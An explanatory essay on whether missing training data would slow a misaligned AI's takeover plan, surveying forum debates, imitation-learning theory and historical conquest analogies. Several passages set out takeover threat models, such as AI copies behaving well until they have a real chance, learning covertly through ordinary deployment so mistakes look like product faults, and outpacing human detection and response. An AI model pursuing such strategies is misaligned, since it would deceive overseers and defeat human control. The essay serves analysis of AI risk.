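# Whether training-data limits slow a misaligned AI's ability to plan novel real-world actions

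## The argument, its premises and where it came from

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which an AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse. In most scenarios, an AI devises a plan nobody has tried and carries it out before anyone can stop it. A common objection is that AI systems learn from examples, and nobody has examples of a takeover or of the strange circumstances it would create along the way. On this view, the AI would have to use trial and error in the real world, where experiments take time and failures attract attention, so humans would have time to react.

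The objection has able defenders, and some replies to it look obvious, such as that a machine could simulate the hard parts or learn faster than people do. Much of the disagreement is about how an AI acquires skill, so it helps to know how current AIs do.

### How current models get their abilities

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two broad stages in which developers set these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio from across the internet. When trained on text, it predicts what comes next, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights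 to make the next one slightly more accurate. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge of what people have written down.

The second stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, software can do the scoring by checking whether the answer is correct or the code works, which lets the model practise at enormous scale. Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, with failed attempts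 using up only computing time.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can still learn in a more limited sense, called in-context learning. If its input includes an unfamiliar manual or the log of a failed attempt, its next answers will reflect that information. Newer models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers connect them to software with memory, a web browser and other tools so that they can pursue a goal over many steps. A model equipped this way is called an agent.

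During training, developers reward behaviour that looks right and hope that the right goal comes with it, but they do not write a goal directly into the system. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several accounts of how training could produce one. In one account, training on human feedback encourages a model to exploit flaws in the scoring, to form unintended goals, and to seek power as a means to those goals. People dispute these arguments about what training might do, but the debate over missing data mostly grants them and asks what a misaligned AI could then accomplish. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though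 they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

### The argument in premises

Different writers defend different pieces of the objection. Put together, the pieces look like this:

1. An AI gets skill at a task from data about the task or from practice at it.
2. A harmful plan creates novel situations, meaning situations whose relevant features do not occur together in the AI's training data.
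3. The AI can close the resulting data gap (whatever the plan requires and training did not supply) only by making attempts in the real world.
4. Real-world attempts are slow, and people can see them.
5. So humans get time to react.

A comment under the forum post *We will be around in 30 years* raises a further difficulty. The AI would need to run many physical experiments without being detected, yet, like the humans trying to make it safe, it "has to get it right on the first try". Each additional experiment would teach it something but also risk exposing it.

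The conclusion depends on four quantities. Suppose a plan needs *n* attempts, one after another, and each has a cycle time *c*, measured from the start of one attempt to when the next can start with the result in hand. The attempts then take about *n* × *c*. Suppose also that humans need a time *L* (the detection lag) to recognise the first harmful attempt as harmful, and a further time *R* to respond effectively. They can stop the plan only if *n* × *c* is larger than *L* + *R*. The discussion of missing data is mostly meant to show that *n* is greater than one, which leaves *c*, *L* and *R* open.

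### Who has argued what since 2022

Nearly all the critics claim that missing data or an unpredictable world would make takeover slower or harder, and hardly anyone claims that these would make it impossible. Summaries of the debate tend to omit this distinction.

The argument in its present form dates from 5 June 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, for many years the most prominent person predicting catastrophe from AI, posted *AGI Ruin* on the forum LessWrong. The post is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work) would kill everyone. The first item is about learning speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. Yudkowsky took this as a warning to anyone who expects AI to stall where human examples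 run out. He argued that minds much smarter than ours would need less evidence than we do, and that nothing ensures by default that events move slowly enough for us to react. His example of the danger was an AI that jumps straight to advanced molecular machinery.

Nikita Sokolsky replied the same month with *Contra EY* (EY is Yudkowsky). He granted that the AI would be far more intelligent than any human, but disputed the unstated assumption that it could get from a design to working machinery without the failed prototypes human inventors go through. He argued that the AI would depend on humans to carry out its experiments, so he estimated a delay of 30 years or more, based on how long earlier inventions took to mature. He still wrote that Yudkowsky's predictions "will likely come true" in the long term.

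In the comments under Sokolsky's post, one reader accepted most of his complaints about magical engineering but doubted that humanity would have more than a year after the release of an AGI that could plan as well as an accountant. That differs from Sokolsky's estimate of the delay by a factor of thirty. Another reader accepted that even an AGI couldn't invent an important technology without many failed attempts, but wasn't sure it would have to go through them as slowly as people do. Neither Sokolsky nor these readers had measured anything that could settle how long the delay would be.

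In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI could form strategies that run over years, and they explicitly declined to call long-term AI planning impossible. They argued that real events become unpredictable beyond some horizon, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy, and that the AI's opponents would be humans with capable AI tools of their own. Their argument concerns whether a takeover plan would succeed rather than how long it would be delayed. If they are right, a plan could fail however patient the AI was. The other arguments for delay don't depend on theirs and would still stand if it were wrong.

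By 2025 a version of the idea had appeared among people who were not sceptics. Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect AI to surpass human abilities by learning from its own experience. They list as one safety benefit that physical experience takes time, since nobody can complete the trials of a new drug overnight. They write that this "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

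*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published the same month, April 2025, in the magazine *Asterisk*, is the fullest exchange between the two sides. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, held that AI systems have to learn many tasks from mistakes made inside real organisations, which limits how fast they improve. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work and get around the limit. Narayanan said he thinks a long wait before capable systems become reliable is most likely, "but it's not logically required". He also named results that would count against his view, such as a company developing a real-world capability like driving or wedding planning mostly in the lab.

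Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to worry about rapid AI progress that seems to bypass the physical world. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off very rapid progress in software alone. Physical manufacturing would not hold back such progress, which could outpace society's ability to prepare. On 7 May 2026, Tom Reed challenged this general picture in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed (2026) argues that a data centre full of automated researchers would get better at its own tests and little else, because the data for most tasks arise only when AI systems work in the wider economy. He warns readers about his "bombastic claims" and calls one central premise partly a guess. He still expects superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, but thinks it will arrive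 later and by a different route.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue their side at greater length in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI models, disagrees with nearly all of the book but concedes in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that it is the closest thing to a canonical case for that side.

### Which premise each reply denies

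Someone who rejects premise 1 thinks that general ability can substitute for specific practice. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives the standard example that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, though evolution never selected them for either. The example shows that a capacity to learn can reach far beyond the conditions that produced it, but astronomers still needed years of study and centuries of observations to learn their subject.

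Yudkowsky's critics usually overlook how he uses this point himself. He concedes in item 11 of *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at a drastic, world-changing act, "because people will notice", which is roughly premise 4. He infers from this that any AI able to perform such an act must have skills that generalise far outside its training. Sokolsky starts from the same limit on retries and infers decades of delay. Both inferences are conditional, and neither establishes whether AI that generalises so well is coming.

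Premise 2 is vulnerable because a novel situation usually has familiar parts. One long comment on *Contra EY* imagines an AGI that appears in 1760 and has to work out much of physics by experiment, whereas an AGI that appears now inherits the results. The commenter marked it as an open crux whether those results are enough for any particular new technology. Some plans might also need very little novelty. Sokolsky accepted that humans could already cause certain catastrophes without AI. He thought AI would raise the risk of those only somewhat, which the same commenter considered a serious understatement. The premise is true of only some plans, so an argument that relies on it covers only some of the danger.

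Most of the technical replies dispute premise 3 by arguing that *n* can be small. One appeals to sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or attempts a learner needs. Yudkowsky notes that one bit of new information can eliminate at most half the probability spread over the hypotheses under consideration. Picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses would then take about 20 ideal yes-or-no observations, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Human scientists are far less efficient than that, so a learner could be much more efficient than they are. But the bound covers only the number of observations, not how long each one takes to obtain or whether the learner can find questions that split the possibilities so evenly.

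Cotra suggests that transfer, where skill learned on one kind of task improves performance on another, could substitute for some real-world training data. She uses illustrative numbers to describe the AI companies' hope: after ten million rounds of various video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. That would be a thousandfold reduction, but it would still leave 10,000 examples to collect. The other main substitute is simulation. AlphaZero is its great success, but AlphaZero's simulator contained the exact rules of Go, and nobody has the exact rules of a laboratory or a government. Reed responds to the appeal to sample efficiency that no improvement helps when there is no relevant data. He is right until the AI makes its first attempt, which produces some relevant data.

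Attempts may be slow and visible without looking harmful, though premise 4 treats these properties as if they went together. Sokolsky's forecast has AGI appearing around 2040 and then spending decades persuading people to let it run complex experiments and manage supply chains, supposedly to raise living standards, before it turns on them. People have thirty years in this scenario but are reassured for most of that time. In the terms used above, *n* × *c* is huge but *L* is nearly as long, so the delay provides almost no protection. Sokolsky hoped that people would manage an AI's dealings with the physical world more carefully. His forecast is an argument for doing so, but the safety would come from that management, not from the delay.

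Premise 5 also requires people to act on what they see. Narayanan agreed with Cotra that his position assumes a clear warning sign will appear before it is too late. If none came, he said, the most likely reason would be that "we weren’t doing enough of the right kinds of measurement". Cotra worries that companies will use their best systems mainly for AI research, so that outsiders see the results late and all at once.

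### Three kinds of missing data

"No data" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for or against each is different.

Sokolsky's case rests mainly on facts about nature that an AI may lack, such as how an untested material or molecule behaves. Because the laws of nature don't change, the AI can use a result that any laboratory has published, even one from 1990. Where no result exists, somebody has to run the experiment or find a calculation accurate enough to replace it. Both sides cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky considers it an embarrassment for people who doubted that an AI could solve such problems. Sokolsky replies that it gave one stable shape for each protein, while real proteins move and change with their surroundings.

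General knowledge of politics or computing doesn't include current facts about particular people and systems, such as who really makes the decisions in a given ministry or what an engineer has changed on a company's network since last week. These facts also go out of date. But an AI may not need trial and error to get them, since it can often look or ask. Reed thinks that some of these facts don't exist anywhere in advance. For instance, buyers' preferences emerge only when they choose, so an AI in a data centre can't retrieve them beforehand, however intelligent it is.

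Practised skill is the ability to do something, as opposed to describing it well. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. Reed doubts that even perfectly predicting the text of a political biography would enable a model to win the presidency. AI has one advantage over human apprentices, which is that once one copy has learned a skill through changes to its weights, anyone who holds those weights can run a thousand copies with the same skill.

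Success with one of these gaps is little evidence about the others. AlphaZero is strong evidence that skill can improve through practice without human examples when an exact simulator exists, but it doesn't help predict what a particular official will do on a given day. Similarly, a complete file on that official would not make the AI a good negotiator.

Reed's argument also implies that the gaps in practised skill and in facts about people are not fixed. If deployment supplies the missing data, the gaps shrink as companies deploy AI. Almost a billion people already use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. How fast the gaps shrink depends partly on how much of that experience is used in training, and Reed expects that AI companies will have to persuade their customers to share it.

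## Why skill may not reach beyond the training data

Critics of takeover scenarios usually describe the data gap informally, as a lack of experience. Machine-learning researchers worked out a more precise version for game-playing programs and robots long before ChatGPT. A program that copies an expert does well in situations like those in the expert's records, but one mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced. The records don't show what to do there, so the program makes another mistake and ends up even further from the situations it learned from.

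### Copying an expert

The simplest way to learn by copying an expert is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing an action from an observation) on records of what the expert saw and did at each moment. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that language model pretraining is a special case, in which the observation is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. Theorems about behaviour cloning are therefore relevant to base models too.

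Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly a clone's mistakes can compound. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and each step costs something between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert visits, the clone departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, on average. The bound then takes three steps to derive:

1. Until its first mistake, the clone is exactly where the expert would have been, so the chance that it slips at any point is at most *T* × ε.
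2. After a slip, the records guarantee nothing. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most *T*.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most *T*ε × *T*, or *T*²ε.

For *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a slip is at most 0.1 and the damage at most 100, so the expected extra damage is at most 10. About nine runs in ten contain no slip, but the tenth may fail almost completely. Slips do less damage in many real tasks, but on some problems the expected extra damage does grow with the square of *T*, so no one can tighten the bound without further assumptions.

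*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method that lets the learner act during training. The learner attempts the task, and an expert marks the right action for every situation it gets into. The learner then trains again on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the data include the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. DAgger beat earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

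The learner's extra loss can be bounded by starting with a run in which the expert chooses every action, then handing the steps over to the learner one at a time, from the first onwards. A handover adds loss only if the learner chooses differently from the expert, which has probability ε. It then adds at most *u*, the limit on the extra loss from one wrong action when the expert takes every later step. *T* handovers therefore add at most *uT*ε on average, which is 0.1 × *u* with the same numbers. The ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, which the extra rounds of training are meant to reduce.

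If the expert can repair a slip within a step or two, *u* is about 1 or 2, and the bound on the extra cost falls from 10 to 0.1 or 0.2. If nobody can repair it, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound returns to 10. Practice in the world is therefore guaranteed to help a lot only where mistakes can be repaired. A takeover plan would probably include some mistakes that an AI can repair, such as a program crash, and some that it can't, such as being caught lying.

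DAgger may also take many attempts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to *u* × *T*, which is about 100 in the forgiving case and 10,000 in the unforgiving one. The proof shows that this many rounds is enough, but a good learner may need far fewer. A more serious obstacle is that DAgger relies on an expert who knows the right action in every new situation, and nobody has that knowledge about taking over the world. The AI would have to infer the right action from results.

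Copying has a further weakness when the expert sees more than the learner does. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied simulated walking tasks in which the expert could read the exact state of the body and the learner got only images. Their copies became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. They also note that the approach is known not to encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information. An expert who already knows the state doesn't need to look, so the records contain no examples of looking. Human records probably have the same gap, because a veteran official who already knows whom to call doesn't leave a record of finding out.

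### When the length of a task stops mattering

For over a decade, researchers commonly assumed that pure copying incurred the quadratic penalty. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a learner can often avoid it. Older analyses counted mismatches between the clone and the expert. The paper instead used logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Language models already train this way. Added up over a run, these penalties measure how improbable the policy made the entire run, so training in effect fits whole runs instead of separate steps. More records then reduce the chance of a slip *anywhere* in the run, with no need to multiply a per-step figure by *T*.

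Suppose an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the total reward for a run is between 0 and 1. If the clone is chosen from *K* candidate policies using *m* recorded runs, then with probability 1 − δ it falls short of the expert by at most 8 × ln(2*K*/δ) / *m*. This bound doesn't depend on *T*, the number of steps in a run. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 1,400 recorded runs are enough to keep the shortfall to 0.1, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

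In experiments, models trained to imitate a simulated walking figure and an Atari player did no worse on longer runs. Performance did fall with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings require a more complicated policy.

The penalty disappears completely only under certain conditions:

- The total reward stays within a fixed range however long the run is. If it accumulates with every step, some dependence on length comes back, and with an expert who acts partly at random the quadratic penalty can return in full.
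- The learner uses one set of weights for every step, instead of a separate rule for each.
- The learner is able to represent the expert's policy.
- The recorded runs come from the expert whom the learner is supposed to match, acting in the environment where the learner will act.

A harmful plan that succeeds or fails as a whole would meet the condition on reward, and current language models share their weights across steps. But it is doubtful that they can represent the expert, because human experts often act on information that the record leaves out, and no policy based on the record alone can then reproduce their choices. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that when the learner cannot represent the expert, errors grow with the length of the sequence under any training objective that adds up losses token by token. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but for at least one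 simple class of models, fully extracting it is computationally intractable under a standard cryptographic assumption.

Human records also contain mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how a learner can match an error-free expert using recordings of an error-prone one. Under their formula, if the expert acts at random 5% of the time, the number of recordings needed rises by a factor of about 190 for a task of 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. If the learner can query the same error-prone expert in situations it reaches itself, the number it needs grows only polynomially with task length. Records alone are therefore a poor way to learn to perform long tasks without error, though a model can still learn to match people, mistakes included, from relatively few recordings.

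Physical control adds a difficulty because actions such as steering vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in this setting, the errors of a model trained to imitate an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system it controls is stable. Expert data with good coverage prevents this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise links success to whether the demonstrations cover the states a robot encounters. It attributes failures to coverage and training choices rather than to imitation itself. In one study it describes, robots that learned from human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods tested could not.

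Nobody has recorded an expert carrying out a novel plan, so *m* is zero, the condition on recorded runs fails, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the plan as a whole. This doesn't prove that the AI would fail. Many pieces of the plan, such as writing a program or ordering equipment, would be ordinary tasks with thousands of recordings, and the theorem could apply to each of those separately. The weak points would be the transitions between pieces, where finishing one leaves the AI in a situation from which nobody has ever begun the next.

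### The value of noticing a mistake

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest model of a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nobody corrects errors, then all *t* steps succeed with probability *p* to the power *t*. A 20-step plan with a 95% chance of success at each step works 36% of the time.

If each step has a 95% chance of success and the AI notices each failure and retries that step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. All 20 steps then succeed 95% of the time. The retry also raises the number of steps a plan can run before its chance of success drops below 50%, from about 14 to about 277.

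The retry helps this plan in the same way that a small *u* helped DAgger. It requires that the AI can tell when a step has failed, that the failure does no lasting damage, and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. In a covert plan, a failed step might also alert somebody, a risk the example doesn't include.

The assumption that errors are independent is also shaky. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained primary-school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next. Their small language model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. They attribute the difference to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

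Sinha and colleagues found that language models can drift much as a cloned policy does. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models they tested this way fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, after an almost perfect first step. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Their explanation is that these models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another error when the history is full of them.

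Larger models showed the same effect, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These results date from 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. They count against the idea that drift is a permanent feature of language models, but they come from a task that is very little like a novel situation, since every step resembles the last and the rules never change.

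### Rewards that arrive only at the end

Reinforcement learning lets an AI learn from situations it reaches itself, without an expert to copy. Barak and Edelman raise a separate problem for this method, which they call Claim 4. Suppose a system takes a long series of actions and receives a reward only at the end. If every action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that produce a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a 10% chance per step, 35% of ten-step attempts avoid every dead end. Only about 1 in 38,000 hundred-step attempts does, so training has almost no successful attempts to reinforce.

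Some argue that AlphaZero got around the limits of training data because it played games. The rules allow few moves in any position, and the program can return to a position, try another move and compare the results. A planner can't return a real negotiation to an earlier point and try something else.

Barak and Edelman conclude that some powerful systems will be trained with rewards only for short stretches of behaviour, and they doubt that learning on the job would make up for this. By their estimate, a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (fragments of text) a year, while a future AI would train on a trillion. They call that 5 million years of a worker's reading, though a trillion divided by 2 million is 500,000. Either way, they expect most of an AI's fundamental abilities to be fixed once training ends. But people do learn jobs from a few million tokens, so a modest amount of the right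 experience can be enough for an efficient learner.

By 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it on language models, which can already solve many short tasks after pretraining. To build on that ability, Motwani and colleagues trained a model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

The order of training was decisive. Training only on chains of five did not improve the model's performance on long chains, much as Claim 4 predicts, and neither did training on a random mixture of lengths. With the gradual curriculum, accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. It had already reached 9.2% after training on chains of up to four, before the model had practised on any chain of five. Each stage made success at the next one common enough to learn from. In the paper's theoretical analysis,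 the curriculum cuts the number of samples required from exponential in the length of the task to polynomial.

This model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it still failed nine chains in ten. Evidence from larger systems supports the same conclusion. Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the length of software task that leading models complete half of the time doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These measurements don't isolate the effect of long-task training, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty rises exponentially with task length and so keeps long tasks out of reach.

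Claim 4 is still persuasive for tasks where the world can't be reset. A curriculum requires short versions of the task that the model sometimes solves, an automatic way to check the answer, and a fresh start for every attempt. Mathematics and software meet all three requirements, but a year-long political campaign doesn't. Local campaigns could serve as the short versions, but each would still take months.

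The claim also doesn't rule out transfer. It concerns how a system learns, and an AI that had already learned to manage long tasks in software could pursue a real-world plan without a reward signal from it if the skill carried over. In the experiment by Motwani and colleagues, skill from chained primary-school problems carried over to competition mathematics, where accuracy rose by a factor of up to 2.06, and to other reasoning puzzles and long documents. All of these are text problems with checkable answers, so the result is at best weak evidence that such skill would carry over to dealing with people or machinery.

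### Practice, and the data to practise on

Reed's argument for the data gap is informal and based on how AI companies work. The title of his essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects this to happen to the tests that automated researchers would rely on.

Reed first points out that current models' abilities are uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law, and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Reed takes this as a sign that models get good at what they practise, and that no single general ability improves everything at once. He adds that Mechanize describes each training environment it builds as about a week of one engineer's work to correct one observed failure. If skills transferred easily between tasks, it would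 be strange to spend money on such narrow fixes.

Reed then argues that companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Programmers leave their work behind as text, so a model that predicts code is doing the task itself. For most other work, people leave descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on those to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write compellingly about Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online, but doesn't play it well. He guesses that developing AI coding without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most tasks are in that position now.

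The usual answer is greater sample efficiency. Reed attributes most past gains in efficiency to better data and a smaller share to better algorithms. He also argues that efficiency does not help without relevant data, and the formula from Foster and colleagues supports this. Better prior knowledge reduces *K*, the number of candidate policies, but the formula gives no guarantee while *m* is zero and more than one candidate remains.

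A stronger version of the answer is that automated researchers could invent an AI that learns quickly on the job and so needs little preparation. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. Human learning evolved in response to such a range. He expects the plans of an AI fresh from the data centre to fail quickly, as his own weeks of planning for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, collapse within about five minutes of play.

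The unevenness Reed describes is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his, because skill can depend heavily on practice and still transfer in part. He says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning will bring anything except piecemeal progress. The maths curriculum is a small piece of evidence to the contrary, since practice on easy chained problems improved performance on harder and different ones. Individual failures are also poor evidence about the long term, because the next model may not fail in the same ways.

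Reed's claim about data is stronger for a whole plan than for its parts, many of which would be ordinary work. He exempts coding from his argument, and in a footnote also some marketing, communications and legal work, because an AI company can be its own customer for those. Even in coding, he sees a gap between tests and real work, because the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. That gap is serious, but a misaligned AI needs only the skills that its plan uses, so the argument is least reassuring about a plan that relies mostly on code and text.

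Reed's doubt about on-the-job learning applies to an AI in a sealed data centre. But he expects models to work in one industry after another, where they would meet the varied problems he says are missing. A misaligned AI could then get much of its practice by doing ordinary jobs. Its mistakes would look like any other product's faults, and its developers would help correct them.

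## What existing human records supply

People have earned money, run organisations, done research and won allies for thousands of years, and many of them wrote about it. If a takeover needed only activities like these, the records would mainly lack examples of moving from one to another.

### Ordinary skills in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the danger doesn't depend on AI being smarter than people. He considers an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has just trained one can run a great many copies on the same hardware. Using cost estimates from a report by Cotra and assuming the system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky calculates that several hundred million copies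 could run for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine.

However, Karnofsky starts by assuming human-level skill, which Reed doubts companies can reach without data from real work. Karnofsky describes what would follow if AI closed the ordinary gaps, but leaves open whether reading would be enough to close them.

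Companies are spending heavily to close these gaps anyway. An AI that could run a multinational business would have practised long-range planning, negotiation, supervision and computer security, because customers want those skills, and a takeover would require much the same ones. Hundreds of millions of copies could specialise, as employees do, so no single copy would need to be the best in the world at every skill.

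Running more copies of a model doesn't fill the gaps in its knowledge, because every copy has the same gaps. If one misjudges how a government would react to a threat, the rest probably will too. Copies can run many attempts in parallel, but when each attempt depends on the result of the last, adding copies doesn't shorten the wait.

Some steps in Karnofsky's scenario would still be new. The AIs would run on servers that humans could switch off, a problem no human rebel has faced. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for them but guesses that a large population of AIs would find a way around it, though he calls his account of how "necessarily speculative". No one has ever coordinated hundreds of millions of workers without their employers' knowledge, or overpowered every government at once, which is the scenario's last step. The AIs mostly behave well until they have a real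 chance, because isolated revolts would fail. Waiting keeps them hidden, but it also means they can't practice the last step, for which they have the least data.

### Old campaigns as a guide

The closest thing to a record of that last step is the history of conquest. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses it to argue that it is simplistic to think a group needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over. His counterexamples are three Iberian commanders of the early sixteenth century who each beat far larger opponents. Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand European soldiers to seize the ports of the Indian Ocean.

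Better weapons and ships explain part of this. To show that they don't explain all of it, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country much better than Cortés did. He thinks they lacked experience of this sort of venture.

| Commander | Experience he could draw on | What he had to find out on the spot |
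|---|---|---|
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, by 1513 | More than a century of Portuguese voyages, captured ports and fort-building around Africa | Which local forces would fight beside him |
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | Spanish conquests in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean | Which of the Aztecs' subjects and rivals would change sides |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, 1530s | Cortés's success in Mexico, and his own two decades in the Americas | How badly a civil war had divided the Inca empire |

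The middle column gives the evidence for carry-over. Methods that had worked in one place worked again thousands of kilometres away, against people the newcomers had never met. But the newcomers had learned mostly through practice. Cortés had taken part in the conquest of Cuba, and Pizarro had led two earlier expeditions down the same coast that ended without a conquest. Pizarro's need for several attempts gives the critics some support. However, the delay does not seem to have helped the Incas much, since they had several years between his first voyage and his last and still had no effective defence when he came.

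The items in the right-hand column weren't in any Spanish or Portuguese archive. They mattered greatly to the outcome, since local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army by Kokotajlo's count. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that an AI might work through people who follow its advice. Another reading is that the Aztecs' neighbours overthrew them with some Spanish help. On either reading, Cortés had to learn after he arrived who hated whom, and he did so by talking to people, without losing a war first.

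The main objection from Kokotajlo's readers was disease. Smallpox, measles and other illnesses from Europe killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity, so the conquerors' strategy may hardly have mattered. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that disease can't have cut the defenders' strength by more than about 90%, which would turn odds of a thousand to one into a hundred to one. His critics thought that a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, and keeps much less than a tenth of its power. Kokotajlo then read several histories of the period and said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

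The reply about Afonso is sound but limited, because he took strategic ports, with the help of ships suited to the job, and did not conquer a continent. The examples also suffer from selection bias, since these three men are famous because they won. Kokotajlo points out that three such victories from one small corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be luck, and he is probably right that the Iberians had some real advantage. But a list of winners doesn't show how often such ventures fail, and the argument about AI depends on how many failures a plan needs before it succeeds.

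Defenders can learn from records too. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers that had much better weapons, but it modernised its army and economy and was not conquered. Kokotajlo suggests that Japan's leaders were not at the same disadvantage in experience. Governments facing a misaligned AI would have the same histories of conquest as the AI, along with essays describing takeover scenarios.

The histories are also biased. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards left extensive letters and memoirs that recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childish. An AI that learned strategy from such sources could come to underestimate its opponents.

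### Facts that no document states

A model can learn things from its training text that no single document contains. To test this, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, on the distances between a city identified only as "City 50337" and various known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They then asked the model to name the city, without showing it the distances again or letting it reason in writing. Across five hidden cities, it named the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had learned, for example by picking out a typical food of the city's country from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

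The same paper tested other kinds of hidden fact. Models shown only the inputs and outputs of a simple function could often write down its definition, and could also compute its inverse. Models shown only individual coin flips became sensitive to how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the paper compared them.

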